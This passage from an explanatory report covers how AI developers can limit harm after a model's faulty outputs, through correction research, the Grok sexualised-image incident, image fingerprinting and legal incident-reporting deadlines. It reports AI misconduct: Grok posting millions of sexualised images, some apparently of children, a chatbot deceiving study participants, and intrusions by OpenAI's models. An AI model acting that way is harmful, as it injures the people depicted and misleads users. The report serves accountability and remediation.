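Two meta-analyses found that false information still influences people after it has been corrected, but their estimates of the remaining effect differ widely. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues published one in 2017, covering 52 samples and 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterward, and this effect was stronger when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the false claim. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05, which only just differed from zero. The two analyses drew on different experiments, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

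Walter and Tukachinsky's findings on what makes corrections work are more useful to a developer. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim and gave a coherent account. They worked worse when the original source seemed credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, and when time had passed before the correction. These findings suggest that a message in the same assistant a day later, giving the right dose and explaining why the first was wrong, should work better than a press release two weeks later.

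A conversation may correct false beliefs even better. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported on people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In the later study by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation more than reversed a chatbot's deception. Both studies relied on participants who stayed to talk. A developer could have the current version reopen the affected conversation and answer questions, though some people will not want advice from the assistant that has just misled them. A correction changes only what people believe, so a parent who has already given the wrong dose needs medical help instead.

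### When copies have spread

The sexualised images that people made with Grok around the start of 2026 show how little a developer can withdraw once a public output spreads. The earlier figure of 6,700 images an hour came from a one-day count. Two later estimates covered longer periods. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 11,400 an hour.

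The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. The campaign group counted men and children as well as women, included swimwear, and did not check whether the people shown had agreed. Its sample of 20,000 images is large enough to make its total fairly precise under its own definition. Its estimate of 23,000 images that appeared to show children rests on 101 images in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Nobody can say how many of the 3 million images broke the law, but all three estimates come to thousands of images an hour.

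The day after X's block of 14 January, the campaign group found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still publicly visible in posts on X.

Besides deleting posts, a developer can use the original of each image its model made to calculate a digital fingerprint, then give the fingerprints to other platforms so they can block the images without anyone having to look at them. This catches copies and slightly altered versions, but not heavily edited ones or those on sites that do not take part. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since May 2026 required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request still has to come from the victim, who may not yet know the image exists. Grok's records would have identified the posts before anyone complained, at least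 where the person pictured was another user of X.

If false text has spread into articles, the team can search for any mention of the wrong detail, as Liu's simulation suggests, then contact publishers and post a dated correction that search engines can find.

### Reporting what happened

Outsiders can sometimes limit harm that the developer cannot. A poison centre can warn hospitals about a wrong dose, and another developer can check whether its own model makes the same mistake. But they can act only if the developer tells them what happened. Australia's government did not hear of one of the intrusions by OpenAI's models for about three months.

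The law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it asks for a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so a few wrong doses would probably not qualify.

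Ten days is far too long for a parent with the wrong dose to wait, so the legal report is only a minimum. The team should warn the people affected, and anyone who can help them, on the day it confirms the fault. A useful report gives the dates, the number of exposures, how the team found the fault, how many cases it has confirmed, how many it thinks it missed, and whether other versions could still have the fault. Developers may reasonably fear that such a report will invite lawsuits, but a team that agrees on its contents before the trial is less likely to spend the first two days arguing about them.
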